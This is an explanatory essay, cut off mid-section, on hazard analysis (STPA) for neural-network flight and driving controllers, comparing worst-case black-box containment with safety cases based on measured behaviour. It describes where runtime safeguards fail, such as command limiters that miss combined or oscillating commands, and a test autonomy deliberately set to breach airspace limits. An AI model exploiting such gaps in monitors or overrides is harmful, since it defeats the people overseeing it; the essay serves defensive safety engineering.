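# Treating a Learned Autonomy as a Black Box in a Safety Analysis

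## Hazard analysis and learned controllers

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that works out how a machine could cause harm and how to prevent it, preferably before the machine is built. Its older methods were developed for hardware that breaks, and they fit badly with the neural networks that now control some aircraft, cars and robots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training. Engineers call a learned controller of this kind an agent. Nobody wrote down its rules, and nobody can simply read them off the weights. An analyst can still treat the agent as a black box, describing it only by its inputs and outputs, and ask what happens to the rest of the system when it issues a harmful command. People disagree about how much safety this approach can establish, partly because they use "black box" for two different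 assumptions. The difference between them becomes clear only after seeing how a hazard analysis ordinarily treats a controller.

### Losses, hazards and requirements

Engineers who analyse learned controllers have often used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The method treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because nothing kept the system within safe limits, whether or not any part broke. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) begin with the outcomes people want to avoid. A loss involves something stakeholders value and will not accept losing, such as a life, a vehicle or a mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. For example, two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state, and a collision between them would be a loss.

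Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers can control only the hazards. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas may hurt nobody if the wind blows away from the town, but its designers cannot control the wind, so they must prevent the release. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. "Brake failure" is a cause of hazards rather than a hazard itself, because it refers to a part and not to a condition of the whole system.

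A safety requirement follows almost mechanically from negating a hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the requirement is that they keep the minimum separation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead. It lists five losses and six hazards, including too little separation, loss of control, and a manoeuvre violent enough to injure the safety pilot or overstress the airframe, and pairs each hazard with its requirement. None of the six hazards mentions the network, so at this stage it makes no difference what is inside the controller. Three of the hazards go back to earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, one of which concerned a wingman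 with a conventional controller.

### Four steps on one control loop

In the first step of STPA, which Leveson and Thomas call defining the purpose of the analysis, analysts identify the losses, hazards and requirements. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which should apply the wheel brakes after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, for instance because it doesn't slow down enough after touchdown.

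The second step in STPA is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The brake unit sends commands to the wheel brakes and receives feedback from wheel-speed sensors and from switches that register weight on the wheels. The flight crew are above the unit in the structure. They arm it, watch it, and can brake by hand or switch it off. STPA gives every controller a process model and a decision rule. The process model is the set of assumptions the controller uses about the thing it controls. For the brake unit, these are stored values such as "the aircraft has landed". The decision rule picks a command given those values. A human pilot's equivalents are a mental model and a set of procedures. An arrow from the crew to the brake unit means only that the crew can send a command, so the drawing does not guarantee good behaviour.

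In step three the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong duration. Braking, for example, can be safe or unsafe depending on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies the same questions to a neural network that flies a simulated delivery drone through a forest, and the answers are comparable to those for the brake.

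| How the command is unsafe | Automatic brake | Learned drone controller |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the unit | No avoidance manoeuvre as the drone nears an obstacle |
| Given | Braking during a normal takeoff | Avoidance manoeuvre with no obstacle there |
| Mistimed | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Manoeuvre starts too late to clear the obstacle |
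| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | Manoeuvre too weak to keep a safe distance |

The drone's last entry is slightly misplaced because the handbook classifies a command of insufficient strength under "given". Leveson and Thomas maintain that the four types are provably complete. They also tell the analyst to list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard is in place to catch it or it would cause harm only under unfavorable conditions, because STPA is a worst-case method.

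In step four, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe one could fail to take effect, as when the brake unit sends its command but a wiring error stops it from arriving. To explain an unsafe control action, the analyst works backwards into the controller. Suppose the unit does not brake after landing. The analyst might find either of two scenarios, each of which would show an engineer what to change. In the first, the unit's process model shows the aircraft as already stopped, because the anti-skid function pulses the brakes and the wheels may stop turning for an instant, during which the sensors correctly report a speed of zero. In the second, the process model shows the aircraft as still in the air, because the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway and the unit has not received the touchdown signal.

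A cross-industry standard for STPA keeps the four steps, according to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, a 2025 presentation at the MIT STAMP Workshop. The presentation cites Thomas's 2024 method for building the scenarios in step four as an example of recent change.

In failure modes and effects analysis, an older and widely used method, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the subsystem and the system, according to the system safety handbook of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. This works well for a valve but less well for the Mars Polar Lander, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses as an example of a loss in which no component failed. The lander's legs unfolded as planned, the footpad sensors registered the vibration as they should, and the computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines while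 the craft was still in the air. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that specialists from several aviation authorities named such losses as a known gap in current practice. Thomas is not a neutral judge of STPA, but the gap matters for neural networks too, since an agent can issue a disastrous command while all the hardware it runs on works correctly.

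### How training produces a policy

Most of the agents at issue are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which may be the full state of its surroundings or only what its sensors pick up, and issues a command. The surroundings change in response, and the agent gets a reward, a single number that scores how things are going. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make commands that led to high reward more likely. Training takes thousands to millions of simulated interactions, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their drone for 20 million time steps.

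What comes out is a policy, the function, encoded in the network's weights, that turns the agent's observations into commands. Formally, training aims at the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a factor just below one (0.99 for the drone) that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the largest expected total. The reward is the only part of the formula that reflects what the designers want, so safety counts only as far as somebody has written it into the reward. Senczyszyn and colleagues found that their drone did not keep strictly to the minimum distance from obstacles, and their remedy was a larger penalty in the reward for coming too close.

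Step four of STPA is difficult to apply to a neural network because the analyst needs to identify the controller's process model, meaning its representation of the system it controls, and the rule by which it chose its action, and the network holds neither in readable form. It may not even have a process model in the ordinary sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 text, treats a model of the environment as an optional element of reinforcement learning, and without one the policy can map observations directly to commands. Many agents do keep an internal state from one moment to the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the general case as an agent that updates this state after every observation and passes it to its policy. In a neural network, however, the state is typically a list of numbers, with no entry labeled as a condition such as "aircraft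 on the ground".

Senczyszyn and colleagues describe the control logic as spread across the network, which makes it hard to isolate what produces any one command. Their extension of STPA uses experiments on the controller instead of reading its logic. They can identify which conditions are associated with failures, but they concede that a causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

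### Two readings of the black box

Two households each take in an unfamiliar dog. One assumes the dog may bite or bolt, and puts up a fence that would hold any dog of that size. The other watches the dog for a month, sees that it never snaps at anyone, and lets the children play with it. Neither household knows anything about its dog's mind, so both are treating the dog as a black box. The fence still works if the dog turns out to be vicious, provided the dog cannot jump higher than expected. The month of watching is useful only if the dog keeps behaving the same way, and it may behave differently in a situation that didn't come up that month, such as a thunderstorm.

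A safety analysis can treat a learned controller as a worst-case black box. Bowers and Thomas (2024) did this in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, for a US Air Force flight test of an uncrewed aircraft, by assuming that the agents "could do anything at any time". An agent is still limited by its interface, which is the declared inputs, outputs, ranges and timing through which it connects to the rest of the system. Their agents received the state of the aircraft, its safety limits and the objects around it, and output commands for load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls), roll rate and throttle. A worst-case analysis assumes that any combination of these commands may arrive at any moment, including one that no competent pilot would choose.

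This reading assumes no good behavior from the agent, even after a thousand clean runs in a simulator. In STPA terms, the analyst completes step three but skips the part of step four that explains why the agent would issue an unsafe command, such as a dive, because the analysis already assumes that it may. The analyst still asks whether the rest of the system can handle such commands. Handling them often means using runtime assurance, a separate and simpler mechanism that checks the agent's commands or the system's state and overrides the agent when needed.

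An analyst who treats a controller as a measured black box estimates its behaviour from tests or operation. Senczyszyn and colleagues used this approach to test a drone's obstacle avoidance agent at increasing wind speeds. The agent succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, 95% of the time at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles like those in its training.

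That conclusion is generous. The still-air figure comes from twenty successful runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate above one in ten. At 4.5 metres per second, one run in twenty already failed. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the analysis lists as a hazard. All of those runs counted as successes, so the success rate did not capture this hazard.

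Better statistics help. *LUCID* (2025) presents a method that uses a finite set of observations of a system under a black-box policy to derive a certified lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe over a stated period. This bound applies only to the system that produced the data. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) addresses later changes to the system, and proposes checking the policy and its safety filter against each other using metrics of their observable behaviour. Every measurement-based approach assumes that tested behaviour will continue, so a change in the system or its surroundings is a reason to test again.

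This is why the operating domain, the conditions in which people mean to use the system, matters so much. Hobbs and colleagues specified one for their formation flight: daylight, weather good enough to fly by sight, no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft, altitude limits set beforehand, and human pilots who take over if any of these conditions fails. A worst-case analyst needs such a list too, to limit the surroundings that the safeguards must handle. An analyst who relies on measurement also uses it to limit what the agent itself will do.

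People easily confuse the two readings because STPA is a worst-case method under either one. It assumes the worst about the agent's surroundings and safeguards, but leaves open what to assume about the agent itself. Following STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that any unsafe control action will lead to its hazard, then estimate by experiment how often the agent commits such an action.

Engineers who agree on all of this can still disagree about how to treat the agent. Some would assume that it may issue any command its interface allows, and make the rest of the system safe against that. Others would base the safety case on how the agent has behaved in tests and in service, within a stated operating domain. Still others would analyse the network's internals, because they think processes there can create hazards that an external analysis would miss.

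## The case for assuming the agent may issue any command

People who test aircraft are used to assuming the worst, because they fly systems that are not yet trusted. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has a modified F-16, the X-62A or VISTA, that can imitate other aircraft's handling and has carried learned agents since late 2022. Its safety trips, which date from the 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the school was letting "completely unproven robots" fly the aircraft, and that every such flight still counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

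Gray is confident because of the trips, not the robots. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, made the same distinction in an interview with Prince, in *The AI Test Force*. He said that very immature software may perform poorly on the X-62A while the crew is "never really at risk". He wanted this arrangement because people find learned algorithms hard to scrutinise, and because one may behave in two completely different ways when asked to do the same thing twice. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, expect certification to take this route in the near term. Until someone can prove properties of neural network controllers, they think the most likely path is for a "white-box" system, whose workings engineers fully know, to monitor the black box and correct it.

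### The argument written out

The argument has three premises.

1. Interface: the agent affects the rest of the system only through the outputs its interface lists.
2. Coverage: the analysts have considered every command those outputs can carry, in any order, each at the worst possible moment.
3. Containment: within the operating domain, the rest of the system handles all of those commands without entering a hazardous state.

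Therefore, nothing that happens inside the agent can cause a hazard that the analysis has left uncovered.

The conclusion does follow. Take any process inside the network, however strange. Either it changes an output or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the interface premise makes it harmless. If it does, what comes out is a command, which the analysts have already considered and the rest of the system can handle. The same claim in symbols is

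$$x_t(u, w) \notin H \quad \text{for all } t,\; \text{all } u \in U^{\infty},\; \text{all } w \in W$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands the interface allows, $u$ is an infinite sequence of those commands, $w$ is a course of events within the operating domain $W$, $x_t$ is the state of the whole system at time $t$, and $H$ is the set of hazardous states. The policy $\pi$ does not appear in the claim, so if the claim is true of an aircraft, it is true whatever the network has learned or will learn later.

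The interface and containment premises are claims about a particular machine, and either could be false. A slow agent might delay another program on a processor they share, or a safeguard might let through a command that breaks the wing. Engineers have to check both premises by inspection and test. The coverage premise is about the analysts' own work. The four types of unsafe control action help, but an analyst can use all four and still miss the context in which a command does harm.

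An analyst can cover a learned controller's unsafe control actions without knowing the network's internals, because an unsafe control action in STPA describes the true state of the aircraft when the command arrives. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave out what the controller believes. "The unit brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct entry, but "The unit brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is incorrect because it includes a cause of the command.

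Containment is harder to reconcile with the handbook's rule that an unsafe command stays on the list even when a safeguard exists to catch it. Applied consistently, that rule casts doubt on the safeguards as well as the agent. Assuming the agent may issue any command still requires trusting something, but it moves the trust from a network that nobody can read to simpler mechanisms that people can inspect and test. This is an improvement only if somebody does inspect them.

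### The XQ-58A flight test

Bowers and Thomas made this assumption for the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. The Valkyrie first flew under learned agents on 25 July 2023, in a three-hour sortie over the Eglin range in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The laboratory had trained the agents over millions of hours of simulation by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the policy, and had flown them on ten sorties of the X-62A. King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* reports that the July flight covered standard aviation and navigation tasks and the safety guardrails. A second flight on 22 August set the agents against simulated opponents.

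The X-62A carries a safety pilot, but the XQ-58A has nobody on board. A remote pilot monitored it from the ground, and at least one crewed chase aircraft flew nearby. The route crossed both civil and restricted airspace. Bowers and Thomas explain why the agents were hard to assess: they were difficult to explain, they had learned in simulation before moving to a real aircraft, and separate programmes had developed the agents and the aircraft before the two were combined. The aircraft's safeguards were therefore not designed around these agents.

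The test team had three layers of protection. The last column of the table applies the team's own worst-case scope to each mechanism.

| Layer | Mechanism | Does it help if the agent may do anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Flight computer clips each command to a minimum and maximum | Yes |
| Aircraft | Flight computer disables the agent beyond speed or altitude limits | Yes |
| Agent | Training in simulation to stay within limits | No |
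| Agent | Agent disables itself beyond limits | Only if code outside the network does it |
| Procedures | Remote pilot can disable the agent at any time | Yes, if the pilot notices |
| Procedures | Crew disable the agent by hand when any abort limit is exceeded | Yes, if the crew react in time |
| Procedures | Briefing on possible unsafe behaviour | Only for behaviour somebody foresaw |

Taken strictly, then, the scope discounts most of the middle layer, and the aircraft's two mechanisms and the people have to contain the agent.

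The analysis took place in three sessions. The first lasted four days, combined training in STPA with its application, and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days and added the agents. The third lasted two days and revisited the aircraft with more detail about the AI. That detail is compatible with a black-box scope if it describes the interface, such as an agent's modes, inputs or handovers, but not if it allowed the team to rule out a command. Bowers and Thomas say that they focused on flight test operations rather than on the internal design of the system, which suggests that the detail was compatible.

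In the control structure, a test conductor coordinates by voice with the remote pilot, the chase pilot and an autonomy operator, who loads the agent's task. The agent receives flight data and consent to take control. Besides flight commands, it can send a request for control and an order to disable itself. A worst-case analysis has to include these two signals, since an agent that disables itself at a bad moment can be as dangerous as one that pulls too hard.

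Three findings came out of this.

The command limiters checked each command $u_i$ separately and replaced it with $\min(\max(u_i, a_i), b_i)$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the lowest and highest values allowed. They did not check combinations of commands. An airframe can usually bear less load while rolling than in a straight pull, so a hard pull and a fast roll may each be within limits and still be unsafe together. The limiters also did not check how commands changed over time, so an agent could swing a command back and forth until the aircraft's motion grew out of control. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that would prevent unsafe manoeuvres rather than just unsafe values.

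Few people would look for a growing oscillation in an agent they believed would fly as trained, but the worst-case assumption made it an obvious possibility to check. The containment premise also failed here for a real aircraft that had already been through the usual checks. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the team applied STPA after the traditional airworthiness and safety assessments, found the gap, and created new mitigations.

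The second finding concerned the auto-disable mechanism, which switches the agent off when the aircraft leaves set bounds of speed and altitude. Those bounds were hard to change. A safe test would place them well inside the aircraft's real limits, but with the existing bounds, the testers would have had to fly up to the real limits to find out whether the mechanism worked. Without a safe way to test it, they could not know whether it would contain the agent. The fixed bounds also could not enforce the smaller envelope that the team had cleared for the test, so the team needed a new protection mechanism.

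The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was active or what it was doing. The display showed an "autonomy mode", but the aircraft could be in that mode when the agent was not in control. MIT AeroAstro describes the resulting confusion over who was flying as potentially catastrophic. Bowers and Thomas asked for an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

That last problem does not depend on a neural network. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, applied the same method to a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320 and found an indicator with the same flaw. It showed that an automatic control mode was healthy and able to take over, but not whether it had done so. Defects like this are in the connections between people and machines, and an analyst can find them without examining the controller's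 internals.

The safeguards can also add hazards. When the agent gave up control, a scripted manoeuvre brought the aircraft to zero roll and zero pitch, held its speed and handed control to the remote pilot. MIT AeroAstro reports that this manoeuvre introduced unforeseen risks. The manoeuvre's inputs in the control structure are airspeed, altitude, load factor, roll and pitch, so it would presumably level the wings even if the chase aircraft were in the way.

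Bowers and Thomas called the three layers "effective but imperfect". The mechanisms on the aircraft would not have prevented all the likely problems. Extra test procedures could make up for this, but they tended to be heavy-handed, and some fixes were only patches because the design was already settled. They recommended doing the analysis during design.

The July flight was too weak a test to support the claim by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, that it had "proved out" the safety framework. Its agents had learned in simulation to respect the limits, and an agent that behaves well does little to test the limiters. A controller built to misbehave is a better test. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules* describes one on a small uncrewed aircraft, the Osprey MK III, whose autonomy was set to break its airspace limits. Each time the aircraft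 came close to the boundary, a watchdog function disengaged the autonomy and sent the aircraft back to a chosen point. This is direct evidence of containment, but only for one kind of misbehaviour.

### Have Leash

Hobbs and colleagues analysed their hypothetical formation flight, which they named Have Leash, to find requirements before anyone developed the system. The wingman would be the X-62A or a Learjet with similar equipment. Besides the three hazards already described, they list leaving the permitted airspace, failing to keep the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations.

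Their control structure has two levels. The outer level contains the ground station, the lead aircraft, the wingman and any other nearby aircraft. The inner level is inside the wingman, where the network sends its desired command to a runtime assurance system. If the command keeps the aircraft clear of the lead and inside its airspace, the system passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe command. A selector receives the result along with the safety pilot's commands, and sends one or the other to the airframe. A separate envelope monitor switches the selector to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as speed or angle of attack, or when the pilot asks for control.

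The network thus cannot command the control surfaces directly. But it does report its status, its faults and an explanation of its plan to the crew, and a worst-case analysis has to include these messages because a reassuring one could keep a pilot from stepping in.

Hobbs and colleagues devote very little of their analysis to the network's own unsafe commands. They put every harmful flight command into one entry, whether it would bring the aircraft too close to the lead, out of its airspace or out of control. They give that entry one cause, that training did not consider safety constraints, and one requirement, that the network be trained with penalties or with the runtime assurance switched on. Three more entries cover a missing command, a command at the wrong time and missing data. Hobbs and colleagues derive five requirements from the network's output and sixteen from the output of the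 runtime assurance system.

The imbalance is to be expected if the work goes into the part that has to be right. Hobbs and colleagues describe in detail how the runtime assurance system could fail. The aircraft could be outside the range of conditions the system was designed for, or the system could act on a faulty position report. It could send a speed in feet per second to a selector that takes knots. A crew member could enter the wrong geofence (the boundary of the permitted airspace), or switch the system back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead aircraft.

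It must correct any command that would break separation or take the aircraft out of the airspace, keep its own manoeuvres within the limits of the airframe and the pilot, and intervene only when necessary. If it fails, it must alert the pilot and hand over, with a contingency plan in place. For the lead aircraft's position report, both aircraft must check that each value is reasonable, the lead must flag known bad values, and the wingman must tolerate small delays. Working through the signals also showed that nobody had specified a check that the wingman starts each test far enough from the lead and the geofence for a violation to be preventable.

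All of this holds only under a long list of operating assumptions, including limits on weather, daylight and traffic. Only two aircraft fly in formation, the lead aircraft deviates from its pre-planned manoeuvres only within bounds, and no adversary interferes. The team plans every scenario in advance, runs it in simulation first, and tests the safeguards with a scripted controller as well as with the network. The analysis covers the flight only between switching the network on and switching it off. Hobbs and colleagues also assume that the pilots or the ground crew will notice if conditions no longer meet these assumptions, so containing a very capable automatic system depends partly on people noticing.

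Two details weaken containment further. The turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft, called jet wash, can cause loss of control, one of the six hazards, if the wingman stays in it. But the runtime assurance system does not account for jet wash. Staying out of it is a "soft" constraint, encouraged in training and monitored by the safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues also write that no system is perfect, and that designers should set acceptable rates for missed detections and false alarms. A rate above zero means that the containment premise holds only with some probability, which is weaker than the argument's wording.

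No safeguard can prevent the sixth hazard, failing to carry out the planned operations, unless it can fly the mission itself. If the agent triggers the envelope monitor on every attempt, the monitor ends the test each time and the operations are never completed. The worst-case argument therefore works for hazards that go away when somebody takes control from the agent, but fails for hazards that consist in the agent not doing its job. On a test flight, hazards of the second kind lead to lost data and money. They would be more serious on an aircraft that depended on the agent to get home.

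### What the view makes possible

The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so people can do the analysis without having it. The X-62A is the clearest example. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) reports that one AI flew the aircraft on 9 December 2022 and a completely different one flew it less than two hours later. One of the two programmes concentrated on dogfights against simulated opponents within visual range, and the other covered basic flying, navigation and simulated fights at longer range. By 16 December they had flown about fourteen sorties between them.

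Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that engineers could go out to the aircraft, change the software and try it on the spot, because the aircraft serves as its own ground simulator. The preparatory flights that autumn had tested whether the F-16's flight control system still worked as expected after the upgrade, and that question did not have to be settled again for each new agent.

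The flights also revealed what one programme manager called "some differences" from simulation. These differences affect how well an agent flies, but they matter much less for safety when no part of the safety case relies on the simulator.

The analysts need not be the people who built the agent. Bowers and Thomas, for example, belonged to neither development programme. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School integrated an outside supplier's agent on the X-62A, along with safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits the user sets. Engineers finished the ground testing for that campaign and a parallel one within three months. Such an arrangement suits a supplier who will not share a network's weights, because the analysts do not ask for them.

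An analysis that treats the agent as a black box still requires a great deal of time and expertise. Bowers and Thomas advise setting aside more than five days and inviting the test team, the operators and experts on the system. McCafferty and Bumgardner first drew their control structure from a block diagram and mistook a network switch for a controller, an error that only the design engineers could correct. An outside team can manage without the agent's builders far more easily than without the aircraft's builders.

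An agent can be swapped or retrained without redoing the safety analysis if its interface stays the same, but giving it a new sensor or something new to command means redoing at least part of the analysis. In the parallel campaign of April 2026, agents took in live data from an infrared sensor and directed the X-62A to intercept a real airborne target. The inputs were new, and the safeguards had to cope with new surroundings because there was another aircraft the X-62A could hit.

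### Pilots are opaque too

Defenders of the worst-case view compare a controller that nobody understands to a human pilot, whose brain nobody can read but with whom people fly every day. Hobbs and Li write that the black box in their diagram of a runtime assurance system "could be a human controller", a neural network, or anything else that is difficult to verify. Their example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It does this without a model of why a pilot might fly into the ground. The system entered the fleet in 2014 and by 2023 was credited with saving 13 pilots.

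STPA also treats human and software controllers alike to some extent. Leveson and Thomas sort a flight crew's unsafe commands into the same four types they use for software. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that leaving out probabilities changed how they thought about the operator. The team could say that the operator might do something under certain circumstances and look for ways to prevent it, instead of saying that the operator would never do it.

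But the comparison with a pilot begins to weaken at the words "under certain circumstances." McCafferty and Bumgardner add that many foolish commands look logical once one imagines a person with misleading information. Analysts can do that for a pilot because they know roughly how pilots go wrong. The Have Leash analysis shows the difference. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the safety pilot's unsafe commands to physical impairment, loss of sight of the lead aircraft, distraction and unfamiliarity with the safety limits. Each cause has its own remedy, such as a health check before the flight or a rule to end the test when the pilot has lost sight of the lead for too long. For the network's harmful commands, they give only one cause, which amounts to bad training.

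A teaching example in Bowers and Thomas's slides shows how explaining unsafe behavior helps engineers correct it. An uncrewed aircraft approaches a carrier, low on fuel, and aborts its landing. Its software has inferred from a high sideslip at altitude that the crosswind at the landing site is too strong, and it follows a rule to abort at once. The remote operator, who has heard that the crosswind on the ground is fine, expects a landing and does not force one. An engineer who knows why the software aborted and why the operator didn't intervene can add a measurement of the crosswind at the landing site and change the rule so that low fuel takes priority. With a learned agent in the same aircraft, the analyst could still explain the operator's mistake, but not why the agent aborted.

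The ground collision system is also a poor precedent for containing an agent that may issue any command. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and it acts only after a human pilot would already have manoeuvred. It guards against one hazard and leaves the others to the pilot. This narrow, late intervention is enough because pilots strongly want to avoid hitting the ground and are competent at nearly everything else. If the agent may issue any command, designers cannot rely on it to have that motivation or competence.

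A learned agent's mistakes may also spread further than a pilot's. A former adviser to the US road safety regulator argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding. A flaw in a network's weights is present in every aircraft that uses them, whereas a pilot who misjudges an approach does so on one flight.

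The comparison with pilots answers the objection that an opaque controller can never be acceptable. It does not show that an agent is as safe as a pilot behind the same safeguards, because aviation also selects and trains its pilots and has decades of records of their errors. When a safeguard has a gap, those records help estimate how often a pilot will encounter it. A worst-case analysis of an agent does without that kind of evidence, so it has to assume that the agent will encounter the gap.

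## The case for judging the agent by its measured behaviour

People can measure how often an agent runs into a gap in its safeguards, and the result holds as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did during the measurement. Makers of automated cars have strong reasons to do this. A driverless taxi has no safety driver, and no command is safe in all traffic, since braking hard with a lorry close behind can be as bad as not braking. The taxi also has to get its passengers across junctions, which a simple safeguard cannot do.

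The view starts from a claim about where safety lies. A pedestrian's risk depends on where the car goes and how fast, and the network's calculations affect that risk only by changing the car's movements. Safety is therefore a property of the behaviour of the whole system, which means the car with its sensors, brakes and software and any people who help it remotely. If engineers specify safe behaviour for the operating domain and then test well enough to know that the car behaves that way, nobody has to open the network. In symbols, the claim is

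$$\Pr\left(x_t \in H \text{ for some } t \le T \;\middle|\; \pi, D\right) \le \varepsilon$$

As before, $x_t$ is the state of the whole system, $H$ is the set of hazardous states and $\pi$ is the policy. $T$ is the period of use, $D$ describes how often each situation occurs, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a hazard that people will tolerate. This claim holds for a particular policy and depends on $D$, whereas the worst-case claim left out the policy and required only a list of possible situations.

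### Difficulties that come from the open world

Engineers usually trust a machine's behaviour partly because they designed it. Nobody designed a learned network line by line, so it seems a poor candidate for judging by measured behaviour. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty people blame on AI comes from the open world. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, other road users are unpredictable, and sensors register only part of the scene. A car that drove entirely by written rules would face the same problems.

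Their example is a car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The analysts first describe the hazard and the safety goal in terms of the car's behaviour, without mentioning a network. Keeping to the lane is dangerous if the car is going too fast to stop in time, and the goal is to prevent collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The analysts then look for a cause and find that nobody specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where people may be standing. The remedy is to add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and to require that the car can respond to people in them. The analysts consider AI only after setting this requirement. If the car's perception is a trained network, the requirement then applies to the training data, which must contain labelled hidden areas.

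Nolte and colleagues invented their case and report no measurements, so it shows that a failure that looks like the network's fault can start in the specification, but not how often this happens. They also concede that some problems do belong to networks, including the difficulty of explaining an output and the large changes in output that a slight change of input can cause. The second problem makes test results harder to generalise. If a controller responds smoothly, tests at 30 and 50 km/h reveal something about its behaviour at 40. That inference is weaker for a network, so the tester needs more tests to cover the same range of conditions.

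Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that machine learning breaks the usual engineering process, in which careful design gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before testing confirms or refutes that expectation. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world breaks it as well. They would rebuild the expectation by careful work on the operating domain, the required behaviour and the abilities the car needs to produce it. They claim only that this rigour is necessary for safe AI-based systems, and they admit that researchers still lack good ways to turn a safety goal for the car into a pass mark for one of its components.

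### How the road-vehicle standards divide the work

The international standards for cars follow a similar division. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification or performance of some element was inadequate. ISO (2024) added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate or wrong outputs from the vehicle's AI elements. The division applies to the hidden pedestrian as follows.

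| Document | Cause of the hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in a part | The camera stops sending images |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate specification or performance, with no fault | Nobody specified that parked vehicles can hide people |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Inadequate or wrong output of an AI element | The network misses a person whose legs are behind a car |

As Nolte and colleagues point out, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle system and written its safety requirements. The engineers then refine these into requirements for the network and its data. This step is the weak one because the document requires traceability between the two levels without giving a specific method for achieving it. ISO's August 2024 draft did include a worked STPA example in an annex, which is one way to make the connection.

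These standards are still changing. In February 2026, little more than a year after publishing ISO/PAS 8800, ISO marked it for revision. According to ISO, a second edition of ISO 21448, which will replace the 2022 text, was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, as a project that began in June 2026. A manufacturer building a safety case on measured behaviour therefore has a framework to follow, but no settled answer yet on how much evidence is enough.

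### Contracts with probabilities

One proposal for connecting the levels borrows the assume-guarantee contract from software engineering. A contract of this kind has the form "if the surroundings meet these assumptions, the component guarantees this result". For a trained component the guarantee can only be a probability, and the probability depends on the situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations such as "rainy, at night" and give the component a separate guarantee in each. The overall guarantee is the average, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

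$$\Pr(G) = \sum_i \Pr(s_i)\,\Pr(G \mid s_i)$$

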